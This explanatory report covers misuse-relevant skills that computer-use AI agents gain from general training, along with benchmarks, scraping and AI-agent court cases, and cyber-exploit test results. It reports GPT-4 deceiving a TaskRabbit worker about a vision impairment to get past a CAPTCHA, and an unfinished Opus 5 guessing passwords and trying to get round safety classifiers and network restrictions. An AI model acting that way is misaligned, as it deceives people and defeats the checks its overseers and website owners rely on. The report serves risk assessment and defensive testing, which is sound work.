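# Misuse-relevant skills that AI agents gain from general training

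## Computer-use agents and the skills that can be misused

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen or page and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Companies sell these agents for office work such as filling in forms, moving figures between spreadsheets, booking travel and testing websites. The same abilities are useful to people who run fake accounts, copy entire websites or defraud strangers, because most of that work is also reading, clicking and typing. An agent may become able to do the abusive version of a task without anyone teaching it to. Its developer then has to find out which of these skills the agent has, and whether they can be suppressed without making the agent less useful to everyone else.

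### How the agent works

A computer-use agent runs in a loop. The model acts on the computer only through a program, which takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model reasons in text about what is on the screen and what to do next, then requests an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a string. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, which the model can use to check whether the step worked. If it did not, the model tries something else. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

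Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers 17 such actions in the version that its *Computer use tool* describes, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, zooming in and waiting. None is specific to a website or a task, so a list of permitted actions cannot by itself allow a reimbursement claim while blocking a false registration.

Clicking in the right place was at first the hard part of computer use for models. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the model works out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and training it to count pixels accurately was critical. Anthropic warns developers that Claude still sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. Computer-use agents are also slow, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that calls to the model for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of their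 time. To reduce delays, newer Claude models can send several actions in one reply. A multi-step operation can then finish within a single turn, so Anthropic advises that applications asking a person to confirm consequential actions do so before each action rather than once per reply.

### How developers train it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and models that read screens also learn from images. The model learns what a login page or an error message looks like and how people usually respond to one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public internet pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. Anthropic's web crawler does not enter pages that require a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from machines. This rule does not exclude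 the many public pages that describe or picture CAPTCHAs.

Developers next train the model to imitate people. People carry out tasks on their own computers while a recorder stores the screen and every mouse movement and key press. Developers split the recording into pairs, each with a screen and the action the person took next, and often add a written reason for the action. They then train the model to produce that action when given that screen.

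The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program can check. For example, the task might be to enter a three o'clock meeting in a calendar. The model tries many times, a program checks the calendar after each attempt, and training strengthens the sequences of actions that produced the right entry. Because the program checks only the end state, training also strengthens whatever the model did in successful attempts to get past obstacles such as a pop-up, an expired session or a badly labelled button. This is one plausible way that general agent training (training on broad computer, browsing and coding tasks, with no misuse-related skill as its aim) could produce skills that nobody asked for.

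There is some evidence that computer-use skills can generalise from a little training. In 2024 Anthropic trained Claude to use a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Its researchers were surprised at how quickly the model generalised to other software. The model also corrected itself and retried when it met obstacles. In a launch-day test described in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the programmer Willison (2024) told it to open his website and search for pelicans. It succeeded at the first attempt but then failed at a Sudoku. The evidence for generalisation is limited because Anthropic reported its own observation, not a controlled experiment, and the model had already learned a great deal about the web in pretraining.

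### Skills, capability and propensity

A dual-use skill serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an agent that can fill in sign-up forms can register new employees with a payroll system or create fake profiles on a dating site.

An untargeted skill is one that a model has without being trained for it specifically, just as a person who can drive a car can usually drive a small van. A targeted skill comes from training for that skill, such as practice on thousands of CAPTCHAs. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart, and even developers hedge, though they know what they trained the model on. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5's skill at cyberattack and defence "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training".

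Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when asked or left to choose. Tests can confuse the two, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic therefore also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. In a test of running an online influence campaign, the finished version of Opus 5 refused, which is evidence about its propensity. Its capability had to be judged from the helpful-only version, which fell well short of the skill needed to run a campaign on its own.

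A more capable computer-use agent can also be better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of long computer-use tasks, against Sol's 65.7%. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and Sol scored 22.0%. The safety test covers harm that the agent causes unprompted, not harm that a user requests, so it doesn't measure misuse.

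Four skills matter most here:

- Passing bot detection, meaning the methods by which a website tells automated visitors from people. Some sites set a CAPTCHA. Others rely on a non-interactive check, which sets no puzzle and judges the browser, the session and the account instead.
- Scraping, the collection of data in bulk from websites. Price-comparison services and academics do it, and so do people compiling lists of targets.
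- Account creation, which is ordinary when a person opens one account and abusive when somebody opens hundreds under invented names.
- Fraud steps, the separate pieces of work that make up a fraud, such as writing to a victim or filling in a payment page. Taken alone, many of them look like customer service or bookkeeping.

### How good agents now are

The usual benchmark for computer-use agents is OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop. The research organisation Epoch AI counts 361 tasks. In each one, the agent gets an instruction and a Linux virtual machine, and a program checks the outcome. People generally succeed on 70% to 75% of the tasks, according to Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the time that worked from screenshots alone, scored 14.9%, or 22.0% when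 it could take more steps.

Agents have since passed the human figure. In June, R&D World (2026) collected developers' own results on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the same test. Scores ranged from 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the officially verified results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%.

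Those tasks are short, so researchers built a harder test, OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Steel, a site that tracks the results, lists examples such as submitting a reimbursement claim, completing a student visa form, and choosing a hotel suite but stopping before the page asks for personal details. The newest scores are for version 2.1 and appear in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model it released on 9 November 2026.

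| Date | Test | Agent | Score | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OSWorld | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 70–75% | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 70–75% (original OSWorld) | Yutori |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | no success rate given | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial credit | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | no success rate given | Anthropic |
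| November 2026 | same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | no success rate given | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | same | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 81.5% | no success rate given | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | same | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | no success rate given | Anthropic |

The scores in the table are not all directly comparable. Two companies reported scores for GPT-6 Astra on different versions of the test, and those scores are about seven points apart, so a gap of that size between versions need not mean that models improved. Partial credit matters even more, because it counts the share of checkpoints an agent reaches within a task, and an agent can reach most of them without finishing the task. When Steel counted only OSWorld 2.0 tasks completed in full, the best comparable result was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7%, but on tasks and grading that Anthropic had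 modified.

For legitimate work, the stricter count is usually the right one, because a half-finished visa application is useless. Misuse can succeed with a less reliable agent. Someone who needs an agent for only one step of a fraud, and will do the rest by hand, can use one that would fail the whole sequence. An attacker making many attempts can discard the failures.

Speed and price also affect misuse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra fills out forms and moves between web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for Sol. One specialised agent on Steel's list cost $15.70 per task, which is cheap compared with an hour and a half of a professional's time. Ten thousand repetitions at that price would be expensive for an abuser, though the steps abusers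 repeat at that scale are mostly far shorter than these tasks.

### Two early episodes

Concern about these skills predates computer-use agents. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with early access to the model. The testers ran GPT-4 in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution. OpenAI presented the exchange as an illustration and did not report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The exchange shows that an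 agent can get past bot detection without being able to solve the puzzle, which a test that only shows a model pictures of CAPTCHAs would miss.

The second episode is Anthropic's release of computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Anthropic said the feature might open a new route for familiar threats such as spam, misinformation and fraud. It built classifiers, separate models that sort activity into categories, to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With an American election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. In the beta's documentation, Anthropic told developers that it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts, generate and share content, and otherwise impersonate people on social media and communications platforms.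 Anthropic designed these precautions for a weak agent, which it judged could not yet operate at a scale that would raise the risk above what existing tools allowed. The current documentation still lists the limit on account creation, for models that score several times higher. Neither version explains how Anthropic imposes the limit, so developers cannot tell whether the model is unable to open accounts, declines to, or is blocked by a filter.

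### Where a developer can intervene

Those possibilities correspond to the three points at which a developer can suppress a skill: the model's weights, its behaviour and the agent's actions. Unlearning changes the weights, the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts, so that the model loses the skill. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying skill in place. An action filter, a system separate from the model, inspects the agent's requests or actions and blocks, reroutes or pauses some of them.

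Developers combine safeguards against misuse. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with lowering the model's cyberattack skills relative to its other abilities. It then released the model with an automatic system that blocks requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk uses, and opened an application programme for security professionals with legitimate reasons to do such work. Such safeguards risk over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate task. Over-refusal is hard to avoid with dual-use skills because an honest request and an abusive one can be worded identically.

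## Breaking misuse into steps to decide what to test

The worry that agents could commit fraud is reasonable but too broad to test directly. An agent would commit fraud through a series of smaller steps, most of which it also performs for honest users. A tester therefore starts by listing these steps, at about the level of "read the form", and then asks what each one requires.

### Three activities, step by step

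Some steps require only an ordinary skill that every useful agent needs, such as filling in fields. Others require a specialised skill, such as solving CAPTCHAs, that an agent could lack and still do nearly all of its paid work. The remaining steps depend on an outside resource, which training cannot supply because somebody has to buy, borrow, steal or wait for it. Examples include payment cards, network addresses that websites trust, and accounts old enough to look established.

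The table sorts the steps of a false sign-up, bulk data collection and refund fraud, in which someone lies to a shop to get money back.

| Activity | Step | What it requires | The same step in honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Read the form | Ordinary skill | Registering for a conference |
| Sign-up | Fill in the fields and correct errors | Ordinary skill | Adding a new employee to the payroll |
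| Sign-up | Copy a code from a confirmation email | Ordinary skill | Confirming a hotel booking |
| Sign-up | Solve a CAPTCHA | Specialised skill | Helping a blind user past the puzzle |
| Sign-up | Hold an accepted identity | Outside resource | Giving one's own name and number |
| Data collection | Find the pages that hold the data | Ordinary skill | Looking up suppliers |
| Data collection | Pick out the facts on each page | Ordinary skill | Comparing products |
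| Data collection | Save them in a table | Ordinary skill | Bookkeeping |
| Data collection | Write a program that repeats the work | Ordinary skill | Automating a monthly report |
| Data collection | Keep going when a site limits automated visits | Specialised skill | Testing the defences of one's own site |
| Data collection | Connect from a trusted network address | Outside resource | Browsing from home |
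| Refund fraud | Read the shop's refund policy | Ordinary skill | Returning a faulty kettle |
| Refund fraud | Fill in the claim | Ordinary skill | Claiming travel expenses |
| Refund fraud | Answer questions from customer service | Ordinary skill | Disputing a wrong bill |
| Refund fraud | Produce convincing false evidence | Specialised skill | Making sample documents for staff training |
| Refund fraud | Hold an account with a purchase history | Outside resource | Being a regular customer |
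| Refund fraud | Hold a card or account that can receive the money | Outside resource | Being paid |

Ten of the 17 steps require only ordinary skills. The number depends on how finely the tester divides the work, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, many non-interactive checks depend on the browser's identity, so passing one is often closer to having a resource than a skill. Skills and resources can also replace each other. GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA in 2023 by enlisting a human worker, and an agent that can open accounts can leave one alone until it counts as aged.

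This mix makes selective suppression hard. A developer could make refund fraud impossible by removing the agent's ability to read a refund policy or fill in a claim, but the agent could then no longer help customers with genuine claims. Only the three specialised skills are plausible targets for unlearning, and an abuser may be able to buy a substitute for each. The outside resources are mostly beyond the developer's control, because banks, phone companies and websites decide who gets them. A fraudulent refund claim differs from a genuine one because its story is false, which an agent relying on its user's account often cannot detect.

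Breaking misuse into steps helps the developer because an abuser needs every step, so suppressing one is enough if nothing can replace it. Testers should therefore focus on specialised skills that an activity requires and that are hard to buy. Ordinary skills need little new testing, since general benchmarks such as OSWorld already measure them.

### When a step is misuse

Even a specialised step can be innocent. Suppose a blind user asks an agent to buy a concert ticket and the site presents a picture CAPTCHA. The CAPTCHA exists only to check that the user is a person, and this user is, so solving it defeats no legitimate purpose of the site. Handing the CAPTCHA back would be a sensible compromise for most users, but a blind user can't see the pictures.

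The agent cannot check who is asking. GPT-4 made up a vision impairment to get a worker's help with a CAPTCHA, and an abuser can type the same excuse into an instruction. If the developer lets the agent believe the claim, anyone can use the skill, but if not, blind users are stuck at a CAPTCHA that most sighted people can pass. The agent uses the same skill for the abuser and the blind user, so a capability test cannot show which policy is right.

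### Scraping public pages

A researcher who copies thousands of public pages is in a better position, at least under American hacking law. The main case is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, which sold employers analyses of their workforces, collected public LinkedIn profiles with automated tools. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop, then argued that any further visit was "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and that its members' privacy was at stake.

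The courts were sceptical of both arguments. According to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping*, LinkedIn's privacy policy warned members that others might see whatever they posted, and LinkedIn let other companies access user data without members' knowledge. The trial court also objected that LinkedIn's reading would let a website owner withdraw anyone's permission at any time.

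In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld an order protecting hiQ's access while the case continued. The judges compared the offence to breaking and entering. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*, they distinguished computers open to everyone from computers that require permission. A public profile is open to everyone, so "without authorization" does not describe viewing one.

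hiQ lost anyway. Back in the lower court, the judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a judgment, agreed by both companies, for $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to a note in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Scraping can thus be lawful under the CFAA and still be a breach of contract.

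Some research also needs data that isn't on public pages. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that journalists and researchers often study platforms through volunteers' accounts, using scrapers and browser extensions. They warned that a broad reading of hacking law would deter this work. hiQ's victory on public profiles doesn't directly protect those researchers, because the data they collect is behind a login.

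The fake profiles in hiQ's case are relevant to the firm that opens many test accounts. If the firm is testing its own website, it has all the permission it needs, and creating a hundred fake customers is routine quality control. If it opens the same accounts on a competitor's site to see what prices different customers get, it is probably breaking that site's terms. The number of accounts doesn't determine whether the firm has permission, and an agent looking at the registration form may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

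### An agent that shops for its user

A shopper's agent works inside the user's own account. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon when the user asks. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. It does not identify itself to Amazon. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string (the label a browser uses to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

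Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. He wrote that Amazon had put a block in place in August 2025 and that Perplexity had released a version that got around it within 24 hours. He also argued that:

- Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves, so that it can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct.
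- Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details, while security researchers had found that Comet could fall for phishing emails.
- Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, which would damage customers' trust in Amazon.

Amazon sued in November 2025 and said in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful.

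Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", including an assistant that acts for you, CX Dive reported. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity described the suit as an attempt to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

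Amazon's motives are hard to separate. Its letter cited the risk to passwords along with the loss of its own product recommendations, and Amazon has its own shopping agent. But a shop can have both a commercial motive and a real security problem. The alleged workaround is more serious than an agent not identifying itself, because a company that changes its product to defeat a block knows it isn't allowed on the site, while an agent that doesn't identify itself may only be using a browser's default settings.

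The courts disagreed about whether this was hacking. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that it was and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They held that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is a tool. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

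The court kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray conclude that the outcome might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's own servers. That matters for computer-use agents, which can run on a remote machine as easily as on the user's laptop. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service by contract.

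The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to revisit its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter because the ruling depended on how the judges understood Comet to work. The appeal settled only whether Amazon deserved a temporary order, so the case itself was still undecided.

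The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with robots.txt, a file that lists by name which visitors may access which pages. Because Muse gave no name, Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead, according to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

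The law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he wrote that if sites could bar visitors just by writing terms, people would risk liability whenever they visited a site without checking its terms first. But he also wrote that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that site owners need some power to exclude hostile visitors. He asked whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead.

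Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the conditions of use. A tester can put a similar notice on a practice site and record whether the agent stops, asks its user or looks for another way in. Testers can do this before the courts rule, because the result is useful evidence of propensity whichever side wins.

### How the list goes wrong

The most common mistake is to list harms instead of skills. "Can commit refund fraud" is a poor entry because an agent could fail the test by writing an unconvincing message, by refusing, or by having no account to claim from. Anthropic's limit on creating accounts also names a whole activity rather than a step. "Keeps an invented story consistent over ten questions" is a better entry because it describes something the agent does, and a tester can score it without any fraud taking place.

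A list can also count one skill twice. For example, completing a false profile and completing a false refund claim are both mostly form-filling. If both are on the list, improving or damaging an agent's form-filling appears to add or suppress two abusive skills. Comparing scores across several models can help detect this. Entries whose scores always rise and fall together may be measuring the same skill, although general progress can also raise unrelated skills at the same time.

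Leaving out the steps that need an outside resource can make testers overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do. A tester who supplies a working account and a trusted network address may conclude that the agent can complete a fraud, even though most abusers lack the resources to attempt it. Without those resources, the same agent may fail at the first page, and its developer may attribute the failure to unlearning when a better network address would have prevented it. These errors can carry over into benchmark task lists, so each entry should state which resources the tester provided.

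## Finding out whether a skill came from general training

When a test shows that an agent has one of the listed skills, its developer needs to know where the skill came from. If it came from targeted training, the developer can leave that training out of the next model. The developer can't drop general agent training so easily, because it also taught the agent to do the work customers pay for, and so has to suppress the skill afterwards or accept it.

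### How general training produces untargeted skills

The simplest reason general training can improve misuse-relevant skills is that tasks share parts. Practice on expense claims makes an agent better at filling in forms, including false registrations. Similarly, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the improvements that made this Anthropic model better at patching software flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

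A model may also have read about a skill long before it could use the skill. Public text includes security researchers' accounts of old flaws, warnings about frauds and forum arguments about why a website blocked somebody. A model that can only write text can repeat this knowledge, but once agent training has taught it to operate a computer, it can also act on what it read, even if that training contained no example of the skill.

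Reinforcement learning makes a model more persistent because it strengthens any behavior that gets the model past obstacles. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, quotes a harmless example from Anthropic's announcement. Testers asked Opus 5 to rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing, but deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote a program to recover the shapes from the raw pixels.

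In a less welcome example from Anthropic's internal use, a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of Opus 5, which tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found such attempts, and attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Rewarding results during training is a plausible cause of both episodes, though the model could also have picked up the habit from text about people improvising.

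### An experiment on general training

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Renmin University of China, Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University tested how far the effects of general training spread. They put models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the models could run commands, edit files and use the internet. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, trivia and similar material. The models had to find the relevant text among files on the computer, some of them irrelevant, and were rewarded only for their final answers.

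For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same kind of questions without the computer. They also trained copies in the sandbox on mathematics alone and on software repair alone. The table shows how a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored when it took the tests in the sandbox. None of the general training questions came from these tests.

| Added training | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions | Software repair |
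|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 25.6 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| General questions, no computer | 33.1 | 26.0 | 50.4 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 34.0 | 12.8 |
| General questions, in the sandbox | 53.3 | 30.3 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| Maths only, in the sandbox | 51.0 | 31.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 15.2 |
| Software only, in the sandbox | 36.5 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.0 | 17.4 |

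Training the model to look things up in files in a sandbox raised its maths score by about 21 points, while training on the same kind of questions without the sandbox raised it by less than one. Much of the 21-point gain was catching up, because the sandbox had been a hindrance at first. Before training, the model scored 32.5 in maths with the sandbox and 46.0 without it.

Transfer was also uneven. Training on software alone raised scores in maths and instruction following but slightly lowered them in physics, chemistry, biomedicine and long documents. Training on maths alone raised the software score more than training on the general questions did. A developer therefore can't predict which skills will improve just by reading the names of the training tasks.

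The training also changed how the small model worked, mostly by reducing wasted turns. The model finished in 7.0 turns on average, down from 23.7. The share of turns in which it fetched something from outside, such as a web page or a software package, rose from 0.8% to 4.1%, although the answers to the training questions were in local files. The shares for handling files and for calculation more than doubled. But multiplying the shares by the turns gives about 0.3 outside fetches per task, up from 0.2, and fewer file operations than before.

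A larger model that already used the computer well, Qwen3-Coder-30B, changed much less. It gained 12 points on long documents but lost a little in biomedicine and instruction-following. Cheng and colleagues did not test any misuse skills, and both models are far weaker than current commercial agents. Their experiment still shows that general practice can change a model's performance on tasks that nobody chose to train it on.

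### Why a skill can seem to appear suddenly

Skills that developers did not target often appear suddenly and surprise them. Researchers call an ability emergent when weaker models seem to lack it and stronger ones have it. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to do something the software should forbid) only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

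Simple arithmetic can produce such a jump from steady progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent has the same independent chance *p* of completing each one. Its chance of completing the task is then *p* multiplied by itself ten times, or *p*¹⁰:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a tester counts only completed tasks, an agent can appear to go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, even though scoring each step would show that it was already good and became better.

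Persistence can have the same effect. If the agent in the top row notices each failure and gets one more try, its reliability per step rises from 80% to 96%, and it completes the whole task 66% of the time, even though it is no better at any single attempt. This only works if the website shows that the step failed and allows another try.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concluded that many reported emergent abilities were products of the chosen measure. They studied language models of that period on tasks such as arithmetic. Ability seemed to appear abruptly as models grew when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but the same models improved smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly right answers.

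The argument is useful for forecasting, because scores on individual steps can reveal a skill before an agent completes any task. It is less reassuring for a website owner. If an agent's success rate at opening false accounts rises from 11% to 60%, the owner gets more than five times as many false accounts per attempt, even if the agent improved gradually on the individual steps.

ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, lets researchers check how much of a jump in results comes from the way skill is measured. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores 16 separate capabilities on the way to a complete exploit rather than only success or failure. Claude Opus 4.8 showed 5.56 of these capabilities on average and Opus 5 showed 10.14, less than double, while the number of complete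 exploits rose from 2 to 99. Most of that fiftyfold increase therefore comes from counting only complete exploits, although gaining four or five capabilities in the two months between the models' releases is still fast.

Some steps were also much harder than others. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues found that all the models tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards exploiting them within V8's protected memory. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of that memory. They call such a step a "capability cliff". The ten-step calculation assumes there are no cliffs, so a tester should also look for the one step that stops every weaker model. A CAPTCHA could be such a step in an otherwise easy sign-up.

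### Four ways to trace a skill

The most reliable way to find a skill's source is to repeat the training without the suspected part and test again. For example, a developer could train two copies of an agent in the same way, except that only one practises on websites with CAPTCHAs. If both then solve CAPTCHAs equally well, the practice wasn't necessary. Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers may have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a small model, which may behave differently. Leaving out the practice sites also doesn't remove the pictures of CAPTCHAs in both copies' pretraining data. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a small gap between one pair of copies is weak evidence that the practice made a difference.

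If retraining is impossible, a tester can compare the agent with a model trained specifically for the skill, as researchers have done with CAPTCHAs. The gap between them is an estimate of how much special training adds. If there's no gap, general training may have been enough. But the models usually also differ in size, age and other training, and the general agent's developer may have trained it on the skill without disclosing it.

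A third method is to compare many models and see whether the skill rises with general ability. Outsiders can do this using only published scores. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, considers cyberattack skill increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. The institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview, so the pattern isn't limited to one company.

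However, if a company improves a model's general training and adds special exercises in the same release, correlation can't separate their effects. Unusually high scores are also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Special training could explain this, but so could a large general improvement, because Epoch AI measured the trend against time, not general ability.

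General progress doesn't always improve a related skill, either. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in coding, search and professional work, but Anthropic reports that it did worse on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws from a description. It succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives no reason for the drop.

The weakest method is to rely on the developer's description. Only the developer knows what went into the model, but it also chooses how to describe the training and may benefit from describing it a certain way. Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under a US government export control directive. Willison hoped that the government wouldn't shut down Opus 5 as well, because it hadn't been trained to exploit flaws. Anthropic therefore had a reason both to avoid cyber training and to say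 it had avoided it. Press reports don't add independent support. When SecurityWeek wrote that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on offensive cyber tasks, it was repeating the company's account.

### The Claude models as a natural experiment

The best evidence on whether a skill came from general training combines a developer's description of the training with detailed test results. Anthropic had earlier tried to reduce the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. When it released Opus 5 in July 2026, it wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks. According to the passage Willison quotes, it had done the same with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also wrote that it had not deliberately trained Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any cyber skill the model had probably came from general improvements.

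Anthropic compared these models with Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber tasks at the time. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release (Anthropic, 2026). For the tests below, Anthropic switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Besides ExploitBench, Anthropic used three tests:

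- OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test built on a Google project of the same name, gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw in an up-to-date program without hints and then take its exploit as far as it can.
- Firefox 147 gives the model 50 groups of known crashes in that version of the browser and asks for a working exploit. Each model makes 250 attempts.
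- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks with several stages. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

| Test and measure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 54.5% | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16, with prompts to keep trying | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
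| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 13.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 0 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

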